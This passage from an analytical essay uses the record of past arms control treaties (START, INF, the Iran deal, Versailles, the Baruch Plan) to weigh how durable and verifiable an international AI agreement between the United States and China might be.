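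Astral Codex Ten similarly concludes from past arms agreements that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, together lasted for decades, whereas the Iran deal "barely made it two years".

Seven well-known agreements give a rough check on the 48 per cent.

| Agreement | In force from | What happened | Years before it broke down or ended |
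|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923 | Japan left in 1936 | 13 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | The US left in 2002 | 30 |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | The US left in 2019 | 31 |
| US–North Korea deal | 1994 | Broke down in 2002 | 8 |
| START I | 1994 | Ran its full term to 2009 | 15 |
| New START | 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023 | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | The US left in 2018 | 2 |

Six of the seven agreements broke down in a combined 111 years of operation, or one every 18.5 years. At that rate, a new agreement would have a little over a 40 per cent chance of breaking down in its first ten years. This is close to the Plan A estimate, but the sample is tiny and hand-picked.

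The pattern among the seven agreements is more encouraging for a deal between the United States and China. The two that failed within ten years both aimed to restrain a much weaker country, and all five between great powers lasted at least twelve years. But an agreement can be "seriously impaired" without collapsing, and the Soviet Union began building the Krasnoyarsk radar well within the ABM Treaty's first decade. Also, none of the seven covered a technology that was improving as fast as AI.

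New START broke down gradually. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In December 2025, Fella and colleagues wrote that the United States and Russia still seemed to be observing its limits. The Quincy Institute gives those limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 launchers on each side. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

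Each side could tolerate years without inspectors because the other would have gained little by cheating. Secretly adding 10 per cent would have given a country 155 extra warheads, too few to disarm an opponent with 1,550 of its own. In an AI agreement, a hidden 1 per cent of the world's compute might be enough for a breakout.

### Oversight and legal form

Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms agreements studied in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, have no means of checking compliance. The others have independent inspectors, rely on states to report on themselves, or allow only consultation. The agreements date from 1817 to 2021 and come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

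Wan and colleagues did this work at a two-day research event, and their count treats minor and major agreements the same. It also measures how governments designed the agreements rather than how long they lasted. An 1817 agreement limiting American and British warships on the Great Lakes has no inspectors, yet it has survived for more than two centuries because neither country wants a naval race there. The drop after the 1990s is partly because older systems, such as IAEA inspections, were still running. Even so, governments have negotiated few new inspection systems in the past 25 years, so an AI agreement would require a skill that diplomats have little recent practice in.

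Tough inspections may not scare governments away from agreements they have already signed. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, uses the same database to study why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. They found no statistically significant link between the intrusiveness of verification and the gap between signing and ratification. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller where verification was more demanding. Their sample can't include agreements that states refused to sign because of the inspections, which is where Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts the problem would appear.

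Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics probably matters more. American ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Obama administration made the Iran deal a political agreement to avoid that vote. The next president could leave it without asking Congress. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) found that treaties approved by the Senate last longer than agreements that Congress passes by ordinary majorities. This may be partly because presidents send their most widely supported agreements to the Senate. Still, a Chinese government would have reason to prefer a deal that both American parties supported.

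### Whether China would sign in order to cheat

The strongest argument from this history against an AI treaty comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants such a treaty because it intends to break it. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else.

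They see the same pattern in German conduct under Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties. They add that a treaty stops the law-abiding side from learning about the banned weapons while the cheater keeps learning. This would be a serious problem under a complete halt, but less so under Plan A, where legal research continues.

Versailles is a poor example of signing a treaty in bad faith, because the Allies wrote it without Germany and threatened to resume the war if Germany refused to sign. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, Germany's opponents knew about its violations and lacked the will to act, so better verification would not have been enough. Biopreparat supports their argument better, since Soviet leaders had probably decided to cheat before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

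The Soviet nuclear record is also more mixed than their phrase "extremely poor" suggests. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991, more than twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors watched. Fella and colleagues describe more than five decades of "largely successful" nuclear cooperation and note that a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe led to the verified elimination of over 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment. Chatham House (2026) reads the Cold War as evidence that agreements help prevent arms races. But *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls Russia's compliance record "problematic". Russia and the Soviet Union cheated on some limits and kept others, so a treaty partner had to judge each commitment separately.

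Dodge and Hochberg's evidence for China's intentions comes mostly from trade. The American belief that China ran a biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention would support them more directly. But China, which has long had far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia and the United States, has mostly declined to accept limits on them. China argues, according to Fella and colleagues, that its smaller arsenal does not justify the constraints that apply to those two countries. If Chinese leaders saw treaties mainly as a way to hold back stronger rivals without holding back themselves, they might have been keener to agree to nuclear limits.

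American law is also a weaker guarantee than the argument assumes. It may deter companies from cheating secretly, but it did not stop presidents from leaving the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and, in 2020, the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

Much depends on verification, which Dodge and Hochberg consider impossible because the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument. The argument is sound for rules about how people use a model, but weaker for rules about large training runs, because those need thousands of chips that can be counted.

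They propose instead that the United States unilaterally deny China chips, cloud access and expertise. They concede that current enforcement has gaps, and they cite smuggling as proof that a treaty could not work. But denial also depends on stopping those smugglers, and it gives the United States no right to send inspectors to China.

### Violations nobody found and weapons nobody limited

Historians can count only the violations that someone exposed. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, so discovery takes ten years on average. After twenty years, about one programme in eight would still be hidden, and the average delay for those discovered would be only about seven years. The delays in the table of violations may therefore understate how long violations stay hidden.

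Some violations become known only because a government admits them, so the record probably misses others. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier, and nothing suggests that inspectors would soon have found it. On the other hand, the famous cases make violations look more common than they are, because people write books about broken treaties and seldom about ones that worked.

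States rarely agree to limit a weapon they think is decisive, which is a harder problem for the comparison with AI. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. American and Soviet leaders capped their nuclear missiles only when both had more than enough to destroy each other. Good compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of how a government would treat a treaty that required it to give up a chance of permanent superiority.

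Great powers came closest to negotiating over a potentially decisive advantage in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under its Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled atomic energy everywhere, and no country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, proposed that the Americans destroy theirs first and discuss inspections later. Each government rejected a sequence that would have left it vulnerable while it waited for the other to act.
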